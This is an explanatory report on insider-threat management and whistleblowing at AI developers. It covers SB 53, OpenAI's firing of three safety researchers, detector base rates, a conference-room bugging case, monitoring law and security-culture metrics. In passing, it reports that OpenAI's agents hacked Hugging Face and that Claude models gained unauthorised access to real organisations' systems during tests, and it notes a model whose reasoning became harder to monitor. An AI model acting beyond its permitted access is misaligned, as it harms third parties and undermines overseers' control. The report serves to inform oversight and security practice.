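Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the reporter every month on the investigation, and share the reports and their responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any the reporter accuses. In these respects the law is stronger than Anthropic's scaling policy, because directors receive the reports themselves rather than an officer's view of the trends. The monthly update also addresses the Australian nurses' complaint.

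If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This standard of proof helps her because a company can nearly always find a rule that a busy employee has broken.

The main limitation of SB 53 is that it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher probably qualifies, but an engineer who happens to notice a problem may not, and a contractor does not. California's older whistleblower law covers all employees, but chiefly for reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also does not protect someone who talks to a journalist or an outside research organisation.

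### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 centred on outside research organisations. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examine some internal records of the incident, and made Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, the technical contact. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, who had earlier criticised Anthropic's change to its security standard.

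On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's security team asked Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. Investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing on the secret, and they saw that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted chat service. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

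OpenAI says the fired researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Its research leaders wrote that the researchers' own account left out a "significant breach of trust", and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said that using Signal was not approved, but that it was not the only reason they were fired. OpenAI has not published details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

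The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI and say the company gave them no written explanation for dismissing them. Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and had first removed company secrets from it. All three had been pressing OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning visible to humans, and Korbak and Balesni believe this was the real reason. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a letter published on 8 October in which they wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past."

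Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. The three staffers had publicly criticised the industry for weeks without losing their jobs. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that on 11 September Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. He also used Signal to contact Greenblatt, although he had an approved way to reach him on OpenAI's own Slack. Disappearing messages are a common precaution in Silicon Valley, as Korbak points out, but they prevent a company from checking what its staff told an outsider.

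Wang's case is harder to reconcile with just culture. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting work. She says she asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but nobody did, and the two inboxes looked the same on her phone. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access, according to her statement in Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. If that is the whole story, she reported a near miss (the leftover access) and then her own mistake, and the company dismissed her for it. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it presumably has some other complaint. In the same week, its leaders promised to stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

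Outsiders and most of OpenAI's staff can't tell who is right. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had dismissed people for speaking up would also deny it, so employees can learn very little from the denial. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because nobody else knows what those grounds were.

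Events at OpenAI in 2024 gave staff reasons to be wary of reporting concerns. In April it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner later said the leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers, and that he would only have received a warning if he had not also sent the board a memo about weak security. A month later it emerged that departing employees could lose their shares in the company unless they signed a promise never to criticise it. VCPost's *Former OpenAI Workers Issue Stark Warning* (2024) reported that OpenAI dropped these terms and admitted they had been inappropriate. That June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*,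 asking for an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts.

The dispute has since moved to what staff may tell outside assessors. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but the agreements the company announced on 16 November with METR and three other organisations were narrower. One of the four, Apollo Research, may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

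Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the point or Apollo establishes it independently. This guards against publishing gossip, and Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But if a worried employee isn't on the list, the company will hear of the conversation first. Wang fears that staff will be too frightened to talk openly to the auditors, and these terms do little to reassure them.

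### Punishing leaks without silencing warnings

Developers have secrets worth protecting from their own staff. In October 2026, within days of OpenAI's statement about the three researchers, Geo News (2026) reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A company could not protect its secrets if it let staff pass documents to anyone outside whenever they mentioned safety.

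Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a letter in which the dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess. Anthropic has gone some way towards such a rule. In October it gave six METR employees access to its offices and internal systems, and told its staff to share information with them except in certain categories. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Employees who keep to these limits know they are safe. A list of forbidden subjects is better than a list of approved people, because it doesn't let the company choose who speaks to the evaluators.

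However, Anthropic's rule would not have settled the argument at OpenAI, because the danger the three saw was in the architecture. It is hard to warn of such a danger without revealing the secret design. One solution is to report the effect and leave out the design. For example, an employee can tell an evaluator that a model now solves harder problems without writing down its reasoning, and give test results. OpenAI did this when it disclosed in Astra's published documentation that the model's reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor.

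If describing a problem's effect is not enough to convince others, the employee needs someone she may tell everything. Independent directors are one possibility, and SB 53 adds the attorney general and federal authorities for the gravest dangers. A 2016 federal law also lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. A developer should name these recipients in its confidentiality agreements and never treat contact with them as a leak. In exchange, it can reasonably require staff to use approved, recorded channels for all other outside contacts, but it must keep those records from managers whom the staff may be criticising.

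The developer should also decide in advance how it will punish a real leak. It could give the employee written reasons that identify the leaked information and the rule broken, and compare the penalty with those in similar past cases. Someone outside the employee's chain of command should check whether she had recently raised a concern. If she had, an independent director or outside lawyer could review the file before the dismissal takes effect, and could suspend her access in the meantime. A suspension stops a leak as quickly as a dismissal, and the company can reverse it.

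This still leaves colleagues wondering what happened, since the company may have good legal reasons to keep the file confidential. METR's arrangement with Anthropic offers a model. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could say so and state whether its conclusions depended on it. Someone reviewing a contested dismissal could similarly tell staff whether the evidence supported the company's reason and whether anyone had withheld any of it from the reviewer. Employees would learn whether a colleague had lost her job for leaking information or for raising a concern, and the company would not have to reveal the secret.

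## Monitoring staff and investigating warning signs

Google had much of the evidence against Linwei Ding in its logs and camera footage, but nobody put it together until a tip arrived. An insider-threat team is meant to connect such evidence sooner, but it is hard to do this without treating thousands of honest colleagues as suspects.

### The team and its records

The US government has the most detailed model for an insider-threat programme. After Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of official documents to WikiLeaks in 2010, the president ordered federal agencies with access to classified information to set up such programmes. He gave the order in October 2011 and issued minimum standards in November 2012, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Continuous Evaluation*. The standards require each agency to appoint a senior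 official to run the programme, bring relevant records together for analysis, monitor the use of classified computer systems and train its staff. An AI developer can copy the standards, though they do not apply to its ordinary commercial work.

The U.S. Department of Energy's order *Insider Threat Program* (2024), which also covers the contractors who run its nuclear weapons laboratories, applies the standards in two layers. A central Analysis and Referral Center monitors computer activity and combines it with other records. Each site also has a working group that includes the site's head or a delegate, a counterintelligence officer, and people from human resources, vetting, physical security and computer security. If the centre notices an engineer logging in at three in the morning, the local group might know that his experiment runs overnight.

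The SL5 Standard's control on insider-threat programmes, PM-12, calls for nearly the same mix of people. The Department of Energy lets each site decide whether lawyers join its group, but Thiergart and colleagues include the legal department from the start. A private company should also include lawyers from the start, because it has less legal authority to investigate people than a nuclear weapons agency does. Each member of the team contributes different records.

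| Member | Records or knowledge | A question this member can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | Logins, file transfers, requests for access | Did she download more than her project needed? |
| Physical security | Badge scans, camera footage | Was he in the building when someone used his badge? |
| Human resources | Changes of role, leave, notice of resignation | Has she just joined a team that works with these files? |
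| Personnel security | Declared second jobs, foreign contacts and travel | Did he tell the company about this business? |
| Legal | Privacy and employment law | May investigators look at this record at all? |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which draws on the practices of its member AI developers, recommends five measures for detecting insider threats: limiting access and requiring several people for critical actions, keeping records of permissions up to date, using tools that log behaviour and detect anomalies, labelling sensitive data, and training staff. Monitoring depends on the labels and permission records, because software can warn that someone has opened a secret file they do not need only if the company has marked the file as secret and recorded who needs it. The brief does not cover who should investigate an alarm or how a firm should treat the person who set it off.

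Personnel records are the most sensitive data an insider-threat team uses. In its control PM-12, the US standards agency NIST says that disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime, but it also warns that using these records raises serious privacy concerns. A developer can get much of the benefit by having human resources answer a specific question, such as whether an engineer has changed teams, instead of handing over her whole file, which may include medical history the team doesn't need.

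Investigators are insiders too, and a spy among them could exploit their records as Robert Hanssen exploited the FBI's database. The Department of Energy restricts insider-threat records to staff who need them for their duties. A developer should also log every search for a named employee and have someone outside the investigation team review the log.

### From a warning to a closed case

Suppose a monitoring tool flags a researcher for downloading 400 internal documents on a Sunday evening. An analyst first checks whether information the company already has explains the downloads. If the researcher joined a new project on Friday and the documents belong to that project, the analyst writes a one-line note and closes the alert. Most alerts should end like this, without the employee's manager hearing about them.

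If an analyst can't explain an employee's downloads, they have to judge how much harm could follow and how soon. The investigation can wait until Monday if the documents are still on a company laptop, but not if someone is transferring model weights to an unknown server. The team should therefore decide in advance who may cut off access at night, and how long the cutoff can last without a second person's approval.

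If an alert remains unexplained, a named investigator opens an inquiry into a narrow question, in this case why the employee needed the documents and where they went. The legal member approves which records the investigator may open. If the logs show nothing worse, the investigator can simply ask her. She may say she was preparing for a long flight. If she took the files abroad, she would still have broken the rules, but that would call for a warning rather than a criminal investigation.

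A case with serious signs, such as a hidden payment or files on a competitor's server, goes to senior managers and perhaps the police. The Department of Energy sets written thresholds for reporting such matters, and its counterintelligence office has the first right to decide whether a foreign intelligence service may be involved. Most AI developers have no comparable office, so they need a contact at the FBI before a case arises. Under PM-12, signs of risk can also trigger protective measures, including suspension of access. Written thresholds are useful for these measures too, because they make it harder to go easy on a star researcher or be harsh with an unpopular one.

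When closing a case, the investigator should record whether the evidence provided an innocent explanation for the alert, confirmed the suspicion or left the question open. If the inquiry clears the researcher, the company should restore her access the same day and tell everyone who knew about the inquiry that she was cleared.

It is hard to decide how long to keep an investigation file. The Department of Energy's centre keeps a record of every referral so that it can search past cases and review its analysts' performance. Old files can reveal a pattern that no single alert would show, but they can also leave an innocent person under permanent suspicion. A reasonable compromise is to keep a short record of the outcome and delete the underlying messages and footage after a fixed period, unless a legal dispute requires them.

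### Why most people a detector flags are innocent

Thieves are rare in any workforce, so even a very good detector can flag mostly honest employees. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 of a developer's 5,000 staff are stealing its research, and that its detector flags 90 percent of thieves and 1 percent of everyone else. On average, it would flag 4.5 thieves and about 50 honest employees, so only about 8 percent of those flagged would be guilty.

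The reason is the base rate, which is how common something is in a population before any testing. Here one person in a thousand is a thief, so a small error rate among the honest majority produces far more alarms than the thieves do. The next table changes one or two figures at a time, with the detector catching 90 percent of thieves in every row.

| Staff monitored | Thieves | False-alarm rate | Thieves flagged | Honest staff flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
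|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 1% | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 200 with access to the weights | 1 | 1% | 0.9 | 2 | 31% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent helps a lot, but a flagged person is still slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. The simplest way to get fewer false alarms is to make the detector react only to more extreme behaviour, which usually makes it miss more thieves. If it caught only 60 percent of them at the lower false-alarm rate, it would miss two of the five, and about 38 percent of the people it flagged would be guilty.

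As the last row shows, monitoring only the people who can reach the weights is better if the thief is one of them, because it produces two false alarms instead of 50. Limiting access therefore makes monitoring more accurate as well as less intrusive. This is a good argument for PM-12's approach, which ranges from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits for ordinary staff to intensive monitoring of what the weights' custodians do on protected systems.

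False alarms accumulate over time. If a detector assessed everyone afresh each month and its errors were independent, it would flag about 11 percent of the honest staff within a year, or nearly 570 people. In practice, the errors are not independent. Someone who likes to work at night will set the detector off repeatedly, so investigators should not treat repeated alerts about her as mounting evidence, since the fifth may add nothing to the first.

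A second check based on different evidence helps much more. Suppose an analyst examines the 54 people in the first example, clears 95 percent of the innocent, and keeps 90 percent of the thieves under suspicion. About four thieves and 2.5 honest employees remain, so roughly 62 percent of the remaining suspects are guilty. This works only if the analyst looks at something new, such as whether a project explains the downloads, because someone who just rereads the alert will tend to agree with it.

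A company should consider these numbers when deciding how to treat people it has flagged. An alert alone should never go into a personnel file or affect a promotion, and the first checks should use records the company already holds. If those checks don't explain the alert, an investigator should ask the employee an open-ended question, since the most likely explanation is still innocent.

An 8 percent chance of theft is still too high to ignore when the employee can copy the company's most valuable model. The team can pause her access to the weights for a day or two while it investigates, without affecting her pay or other work. If the team does this routinely and restores access quickly, a pause need not damage her reputation. Dismissing her requires evidence that would convince someone who had never seen the alert.

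The team should also look at who the 50 innocent people are. Engineers who visit family abroad may stand out in travel and login records, and safety researchers may stand out when they collect documents about a risk they intend to report. If such people make up most of the false alarms, the company is punishing them for who they are or for doing their jobs. Analysts may also start ignoring the detector's alarms, as the guards did at Y-12.

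### The recording device at OpenAI

The best-documented recent investigation at an AI developer began with a physical search. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026, a team that looks for surveillance equipment found a recording device behind a television in an OpenAI conference room that executives used. OpenAI said it used its most advanced models to help investigators analyse copies of the device's data.

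OpenAI traced the bug to Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined its product team in July 2025. No court has decided whether he planted it. The evidence below comes from the criminal complaint, as described in an Associated Press report published by The Times of Israel, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

The room had no camera when someone installed the device, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times in September, although he was not authorised to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room. In early October it filmed him going in and checking behind the television, according to the FBI. The complaint also alleges that he had used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. Days before the arrest, OpenAI staff opened an unattended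 bag in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder.

Once OpenAI suspected the employee, it gradually reduced his access to its systems and offices instead of dismissing him immediately. It then suspended his access, put him on leave and took back his equipment. It coordinated the dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. Agents arrested him on 9 October, and the company fired him the same day. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

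An earlier case shows why the timing mattered. In December 2015 managers at Twitter confronted Ali Alzabarah, an employee whom prosecutors later accused of looking up private data on Saudi dissidents, and put him on leave. He then fled to Saudi Arabia, according to the indictment as reported in Courthouse News' *Man Accused of Helping Saudi Arabia Spy on Twitter Critics*. Prosecutors cited Alzabarah's flight when they opposed bail for Alfozan, who had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. Alfozan's lawyer answered that his client had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November, according to Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026).

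A company does not always need to investigate in secret. A statistical alert is weak evidence and calls for an early conversation, which lets an innocent person clear things up. Secrecy makes more sense after the discovery of a hidden recorder, which is strong evidence of a crime, because questioning a suspect could keep investigators from learning who else was involved. OpenAI also limited its response to adding a camera to one room and cutting one person's access, instead of watching everyone more closely.

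Prosecutors charged Alfozan with a single offence, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*. According to the same report, prosecutors said that the Saudi government paid for his family's first tickets out of the country and that a Saudi military official rebooked his wife and baby after a cancellation. The defence said that the official was a relative by marriage and that Alfozan's wife had left because of a visa problem.

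Alfozan was suspected of spying but has not been charged with it. In October the director of national intelligence and the attorney general both spoke of national security. In November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse had refused bail on 19 October, troubled by a letter in which the Saudi consulate offered to pay whatever bond he set. On 24 November he agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now."

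At that hearing a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices and alleged that dozens of them were of OpenAI meetings. The prosecutor also said Alfozan's computer held trade-secret material. An engineer at OpenAI would handle such material in his job, so having it does not prove theft. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded.

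According to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026), the court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, although the defence plans to ask for a delay. On 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to return Alfozan to custody, citing, among other things, his extensive communications with Saudi officials. They were due to argue the request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

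If prosecutors are right that the recorder had been in the room for about two days, the sweep found it fairly quickly. The visits to the room seem to have attracted attention only after it was found. An alert about people who repeatedly approach restricted rooms might have prompted questions earlier, but it would also have flagged anyone whose desk was nearby.

### What the law lets an employer watch

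The federal wiretap law that makes it a crime to bug a meeting room also applies to employers, but it allows a recording if one participant consents. California generally requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, so a developer there that finds a hidden microphone cannot install its own without that consent.

American law is much more permissive about computer monitoring. Employers can usually monitor their own machines and accounts if they have told staff. New York requires written notice to new employees, and the Department of Energy requires banners and user agreements on its systems. California's consumer privacy law has fully covered employees of larger companies since 2023. These companies must tell staff what personal information they collect and why, and collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. California employers that let software make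 decisions such as suspensions or dismissals with little human involvement must also comply with further rules by January 2027.

Under federal labour law, most employees who are not managers have the right to discuss their working conditions with one another, and an employer may not spy on them for doing so. Security teams may overlook this rule, and could easily break it by using a tool that searches workplace chats for signs of discontent.

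European law imposes more requirements on employers. In 2007 a Romanian company dismissed an engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, for sending personal messages from a work account, after confronting him with a transcript that included messages to his brother and fiancée. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2017 that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life. It said courts should consider whether the employer gave advance notice, how far the monitoring went, whether the employer had a good reason, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. The reasoning is relevant to American developers with London offices because Britain is bound by the same human rights convention. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, also has a say before a company introduces technology that can monitor them.

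A developer with offices in several countries can't run identical monitoring everywhere. Thiergart and colleagues leave the techniques, the thresholds for action and the differences between jurisdictions to a separate document. The simplest safe policy is to monitor protected systems thoroughly and leave employees' personal devices alone. Investigations become most contentious when they involve personal phones, as OpenAI found after its security team asked three safety researchers to unlock theirs.

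### What heavy monitoring does to trust

Monitoring can reduce theft. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that introduced software to flag suspicious transactions by waiters. Identifiable theft fell by about a fifth, and revenue rose. Most of the change came from waiters behaving differently rather than managers replacing them. But the software looked for one kind of act that was plainly wrong. Restaurants also have thousands of bills from which to learn what a false one looks like, while AI developers have hardly any confirmed thefts to learn from.

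Broader monitoring has a less encouraging record. In 2022, Daniel Ravid and colleagues analysed electronic performance monitoring across 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers. They found no improvement in performance on average and a small increase in stress. Workers had better attitudes when the monitoring was transparent and less invasive. Employers in these studies were mostly checking how well people worked, so the results may not fully apply to monitoring meant only to protect secrets.

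Chase Thiel and colleagues found evidence that monitoring can increase misconduct. In a survey of American workers, those who were monitored reported more rule-breaking, such as taking equipment. This could be because employers watch workers they already distrust, so the researchers also ran an experiment with about 200 people. Participants who were told they were being monitored cheated more on a task than the others, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among people who felt fairly treated. Cheating on a short task is very different from stealing a model, but the mechanism could matter at a company that depends on staff to behave well where no tool can see them.

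Heavy monitoring can also cause a developer to lose information. A researcher who believes the security team reads everything may stop telling colleagues about her doubts or mistakes, and the team then loses reports that software could not replace. She may also leave for a competitor and take what she remembers with her.

### Positive deterrence

Some researchers at Carnegie Mellon University think companies rely too much on monitoring and punishing employees, and neglect the reasons people turn against an employer. They recommend "positive deterrence", which means treating employees well enough that fewer of them want to do harm. Andrew Moore and colleagues at the university's Software Engineering Institute presented evidence for this approach in 2016.

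Moore and colleagues looked at three attitudes that might tie people's interests to their employer's: how absorbed they are in their work, how connected they feel to colleagues, and perceived organisational support, which is the extent to which employees believe their organisation values their work and cares about their well-being. They first examined a few past insider cases for signs of these attitudes. They then surveyed organisations in a group that shares information about insider threats, and compared the answers with how often each organisation had seen misbehaviour by insiders.

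Organisations with more perceived support reported fewer incidents, and this link was clearer than those for the other two attitudes. But only about two dozen organisations took part, and they had already shown an interest in insider threats. People involved in security answered for the whole workforce, so the survey captured their impression of how supported staff felt. Someone who thinks well of her employer may also remember fewer incidents. Incidents could also reduce perceived support, for example if a company brings in harsh rules after a theft. Moore and colleagues treated the work as exploratory.

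The idea still has something going for it, because grievances do precede some insider crimes and a company can often fix them. The invented workforce above gives a sense of the possible gain. Improving the detector from 90 percent to perfection would catch half a thief more on average. If better management kept just one of the five from turning to theft, it would do twice as much, and the harm would never begin. (The detector's alarms would become slightly less reliable, since only about 7 percent of flagged people would then be guilty.)

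Positive deterrence will not stop everyone. A committed spy may be happy in his job, and a kind manager cannot protect an employee's relatives from a foreign government. Ambition like Ding's is also hard to address, because a company cannot promote everyone who wants to be chief technology officer. But support may still help with coercion, because a frightened employee is more likely to ask her employer for help if she expects to get it.

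Much of this is ordinary good management. In a review of more than 70 studies, Linda Rhoades and Robert Eisenberger linked employees' sense of being supported mainly to fair treatment, supportive supervisors, and good rewards and working conditions. An AI developer could explain why it cancelled a project, give staff a way to appeal against a bad performance review, and offer confidential help with debts or threats to their families. The people who provide that help should not report to the insider-threat team. They should tell employees at the start about the few matters they cannot keep confidential, such as a plan to steal model weights.

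## Measuring whether a programme works

A developer's directors will eventually want to know what its vetting, training, monitoring and support achieve. The best measure would be the number of thefts the programme has prevented, but nobody can count thefts that did not happen. Directors therefore have to rely on less direct measures that are easier to collect.

### From money spent to harm avoided

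The table starts with the measures furthest from actual harm.

| Kind of measure | Example | What a good figure shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Budget, number of security staff | The company pays for protection | The money may go to the wrong things |
| Activity | Courses completed, repeat checks done on time | Staff carry out the plan | The plan may not work |
| Attitudes | Survey answers | Staff say that they care about security | People give the answer their employer wants |
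| Behaviour | Mistakes reported, approval rules bypassed | Staff act safely in ordinary work | The count depends on who is looking |
| Outcomes | Thefts, leaks, sabotage | Harm has fallen | Such events are rare, and some stay hidden |

One of the few figures that an AI developer has published measures an input, the share of staff working on security. In its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic anticipated that it would need to dedicate 5 to 10 percent of employees to security. When it activated the standard in May 2025, it reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in "security and security-adjacent roles", and it considered the commitment fulfilled.

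A 5.2 percent share is evidence that a company takes security fairly seriously, since at a company of 1,000 people it means paying 52 salaries. But the standard was for people dedicated to security, while the reported figure includes adjacent roles, which Anthropic did not define. If only three of the 52 were in adjacent roles, the dedicated share would be 4.9 percent, below the expected range. The figure also doesn't separate staff who work on insider threats from those who work on hackers. And it can change for reasons unrelated to protection, falling when the company hires more researchers or rising when a manager gives a dozen engineers new job titles.

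The same document mentions more useful measures but gives no numbers for them. Anthropic planned to reduce exceptions (permissions to skip a rule) and bypasses to its security controls, and to better track how quickly it resolved them. If 40 employees could reach the weights without a second approval last year and 10 can this year, an insider has fewer ways around the rule, regardless of the security department's size.

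### Why a quiet year proves little

Counting thefts would show whether a programme works if thefts were common, but they are rare. Suppose that thefts at a developer happen at random and average one every four years. The chance of a year without a theft is then 78 percent. If a new programme halves the rate of theft, that chance rises to 88 percent. A year without a theft is likely with or without the programme, so it is weak evidence that the programme works.

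If a director initially thinks the programme is equally likely to have halved thefts or done nothing, one year without a theft should raise her confidence that it works to only 53 percent. She would need about 24 such years in a row to reach 95 percent.

Hidden thefts make this worse. If thefts still average one every four years but the company notices only half of them, the chance of a year without a known theft is again 88 percent, the same as if the programme had worked. Conversely, a programme that halves the number of thefts but also enables the company to notice all of them, instead of half, will leave the number of known thefts unchanged.

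The number of incidents a developer counts depends on whether anyone looks for them. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. These cases involved models rather than employees, but logs of staff activity can also go unexamined. Google had records of Linwei Ding's uploads for well over a year before anyone reviewed them.

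Companies could learn more by pooling their records. Together, ten developers with the invented rates above would expect ten thefts over four years without the programme and five with it. If the programme did nothing, there would be five or fewer thefts by chance only about 7 percent of the time. But companies would have to disclose thefts from them to one another, and some companies do not know about every theft.

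### The IAEA's self-assessment of security culture

Thefts are rare, so most instruments measure things that should come before them. The nuclear industry has the most developed method for assessing security culture. The IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities*, published in 2017, combines surveys, interviews, document review and observation.

Senior managers first have to announce the assessment and promise that nobody will suffer for an honest answer. A team drawn from different departments then chooses indicators, which are visible signs of the beliefs it wants to know about. It surveys the staff, interviews some of them about surprising answers, reads the relevant documents and watches people work. It then needs to work out what drives the behaviour it has found. The team shares a final report with the organisation and draws up an action plan.

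An AI developer could use the method to find out whether its employees read requests for access to model weights before approving them. Suppose 95 percent of approvers say in the survey that they do. In interviews, some admit they never question a request from a famous scientist. The approval log shows that half of all approvals came within ten seconds. A member of the team then spends an afternoon with the approvers and sees that the screen hides the commands the requester wants to run. The developer would have missed the problem with the survey alone, but the four sources together reveal it and part of its cause.

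Averages can also hide disagreement. An average score of 3 on a five-point scale may mean that everyone answered near the middle, or that half the staff answered 1 and the other half 5. In the second case, the company has two cultures and probably needs to work on only one. The team should therefore plot all the answers and compare departments. When Indonesia's nuclear agency used the method at three facilities in 2015, it looked at security personnel separately from other employees. About half of the workforce took part in the survey or interviews, so the views of the other half are unknown.

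The main weakness of self-assessment is that the organisation judges itself. Managers who dislike the result can keep it to themselves. *Nuclear Security Culture Self-Assessment in a Radioactive Material Associated Facility*, which describes a trial of a draft of the method, could not include the answers or the results. The IAEA suggests that regulators may carry out independent assessments where appropriate, but no regulator appears to do this at AI developers. There also seems to be no study showing that nuclear sites with better scores lose less material. Such a study would be hard to do because thefts of nuclear material are even rarer than thefts of research.

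### Do questionnaires predict what people do?

A questionnaire is much cheaper than a full assessment. One of the best tested is the Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire (HAIS-Q), which researchers at Australia's defence science agency helped to develop. As *Leveraging human factors in cybersecurity* describes, people rate 63 statements on a five-point scale. The statements cover knowledge, attitude and behaviour in each of seven areas: passwords, email, internet use, mobile devices, social networks, incident reporting and information handling. On passwords, for example, an employee might rate statements about whether she is allowed to share hers, whether sharing it is a bad idea, and whether she does it.

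The theory behind the questionnaire is that people who know the rules come to agree with them and then behave more safely. In an early test on 500 Australian employees, reported in *The Development of the Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire*, Parsons, McCormac and colleagues found that attitudes explained far more of the differences in behaviour than knowledge did. This is a reason to explain rules as well as teach them. However, the employees were describing their own behaviour, and someone who has just agreed that sharing passwords is wrong will hesitate to admit doing it a few lines later.

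A good questionnaire should give similar results when nothing has changed. In *A Reliable Measure of Information Security Awareness*, McCormac, Calic and colleagues (2017) had 197 working Australians fill in the HAIS-Q twice, about four weeks apart, and their scores were stable. The researchers also tested three extra items meant to detect people who exaggerate their virtues, but these were less dependable. Stable scores can still be wrong, because a questionnaire can repeat the same error each time.

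It matters more whether people with better scores act more safely. The best evidence that they do comes from a 2017 study by Kathryn Parsons and colleagues, in which 112 university students completed the HAIS-Q and a phishing experiment in a laboratory. Students with higher scores did better in the phishing experiment. But employees can rarely give each email the full attention that students can in a laboratory.

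A 2020 study of American hospital workers, *Why Employees (Still) Click on Phishing Links*, was less encouraging. Jalali, Bruckes and colleagues compared 397 workers' survey answers with whether they had clicked on a fake phishing email that a security company sent them about six weeks earlier. (The survey was not the HAIS-Q but covered similar attitudes.) People with better attitudes to security policy were more likely to say they intended to follow it, but this intention had practically no link to clicking (−0.03, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 or −1 is a perfect one). Of the main factors, only workload had a significant link to clicking, at 0.16, and busier people clicked more. All the factors together explained about 4 percent of the variation in clicking.

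One reason may be that nearly everybody gave the same answer. The average intention to comply was 6.69 out of 7, which left the researchers very little variation to analyse. They also asked about security policy in general rather than phishing, and only 12.8 percent of the people they approached ended up in the analysis. Attitudes may therefore matter more than the result suggests. Even so, a developer can't take reassurance from a survey in which almost everyone promises to follow the rules, because 231 of these 397 people had clicked. That is not a normal click rate, since the hospitals sent the survey to more clickers than non-clickers.

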